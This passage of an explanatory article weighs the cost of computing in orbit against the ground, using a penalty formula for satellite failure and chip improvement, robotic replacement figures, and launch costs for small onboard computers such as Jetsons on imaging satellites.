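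Newer chips do more computing with each watt, which makes old ones a poor use of scarce power. Turyshev combines this with satellite failures in a penalty, the factor by which the cost of each useful unit of computing goes up:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{(\lambda + g)\,T}{1 - e^{-(\lambda + g)T}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which satellites fail, $g$ is the rate at which new chips improve and $T$ is the planned life in years. If 10% of satellites fail each year and chips don't improve, a five-year mission has a penalty of 1.27. If chips also improve by 20% a year, the penalty rises to 1.93. Performance per watt with 8-bit numbers improved faster than that from the H100 to Rubin, about 3.4-fold in four years, which would put the penalty at 2.3.

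The full penalty is too harsh when comparing orbit with the ground, because many companies on the ground also keep their chips for about five years. A ground operator can replace chips early and keep the building, power supply and cooling, but in orbit, working solar panels and radiators stay tied to old chips until a robot replaces the chips or the satellite burns up. If both operators would discard their chips after five years anyway, the satellite owner's only extra loss is the panels, radiators and structure.

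Robots don't recover much of the difference. In the later Turyshev paper that Tomaswick describes, replacing the computers instead of the whole spacecraft cuts cargo by 43% but the cost of each computation by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. (The cargo saving is larger than the figures above suggest, probably because hardware in that paper is replaced every four years.) If only the AI chips are replaced, the old memory and network slow them down, so the system does 17% less work and each computation costs 15% more than with all-new computers. A one-gigawatt system would still need 12,000 tonnes of new modules a year, or 2.3 Starship flights a week.

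### Why a more expensive kilowatt can still pay

By the same measure, a small computer on an imaging satellite is very expensive. If a Jetson and its case weigh 5 kg and draw 60 watts, and the extra solar panels, radiator and structure weigh 3.5 kg, launching them all costs about $29,000 at the Falcon 9 price. That is $476,000 per kilowatt, more than three times the launch cost per kilowatt of Turyshev's data center and at least 12 times the cost of a kilowatt of facilities on the ground.

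But the owner needs only 60 watts, and the launch costs $16 a day when spread over five years. Even if designing, building and testing the computer cost $1 million, the total would be under $600 a day. A satellite operator could recover that by selling a few urgent fire or ship alerts, or by using its limited time over ground stations to send down better pictures. For this kind of work, Turyshev recommends comparing the added mass and power with their value to the mission, rather than with the cost of a data center on Earth.

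Processing each picture also takes very little energy. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) estimates that dividing one satellite image into categories, such as land and water, adds about 0.5 watt-hours on a small computing satellite. That satellite uses about 60 kilowatt-hours a day, mostly because its processors are assumed to draw 35% of their peak power while idle. An imaging satellite can avoid most of this idle power use by switching its Jetson off between targets, but an orbital data center has to find enough customers to keep its chips busy.

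Relay satellites such as Kepler's fall between these cases. They already need power, steering and lasers for their main business, so a computer's revenue has to cover only the cost of the mass, electricity and communications it adds. This advantage disappears if the operator has to build bigger satellites or more ground stations for the computing.

An orbital data center has to match the price of computing on the ground, while a satellite's onboard computer can sell results that would arrive too late if the data were processed on the ground. But the market for onboard computers is very small. If every one of the roughly 1,200 Earth-observation satellites carried a $2,000 Jetson, Nvidia would take in about $2.4 million, less than the price of one Blackwell rack.
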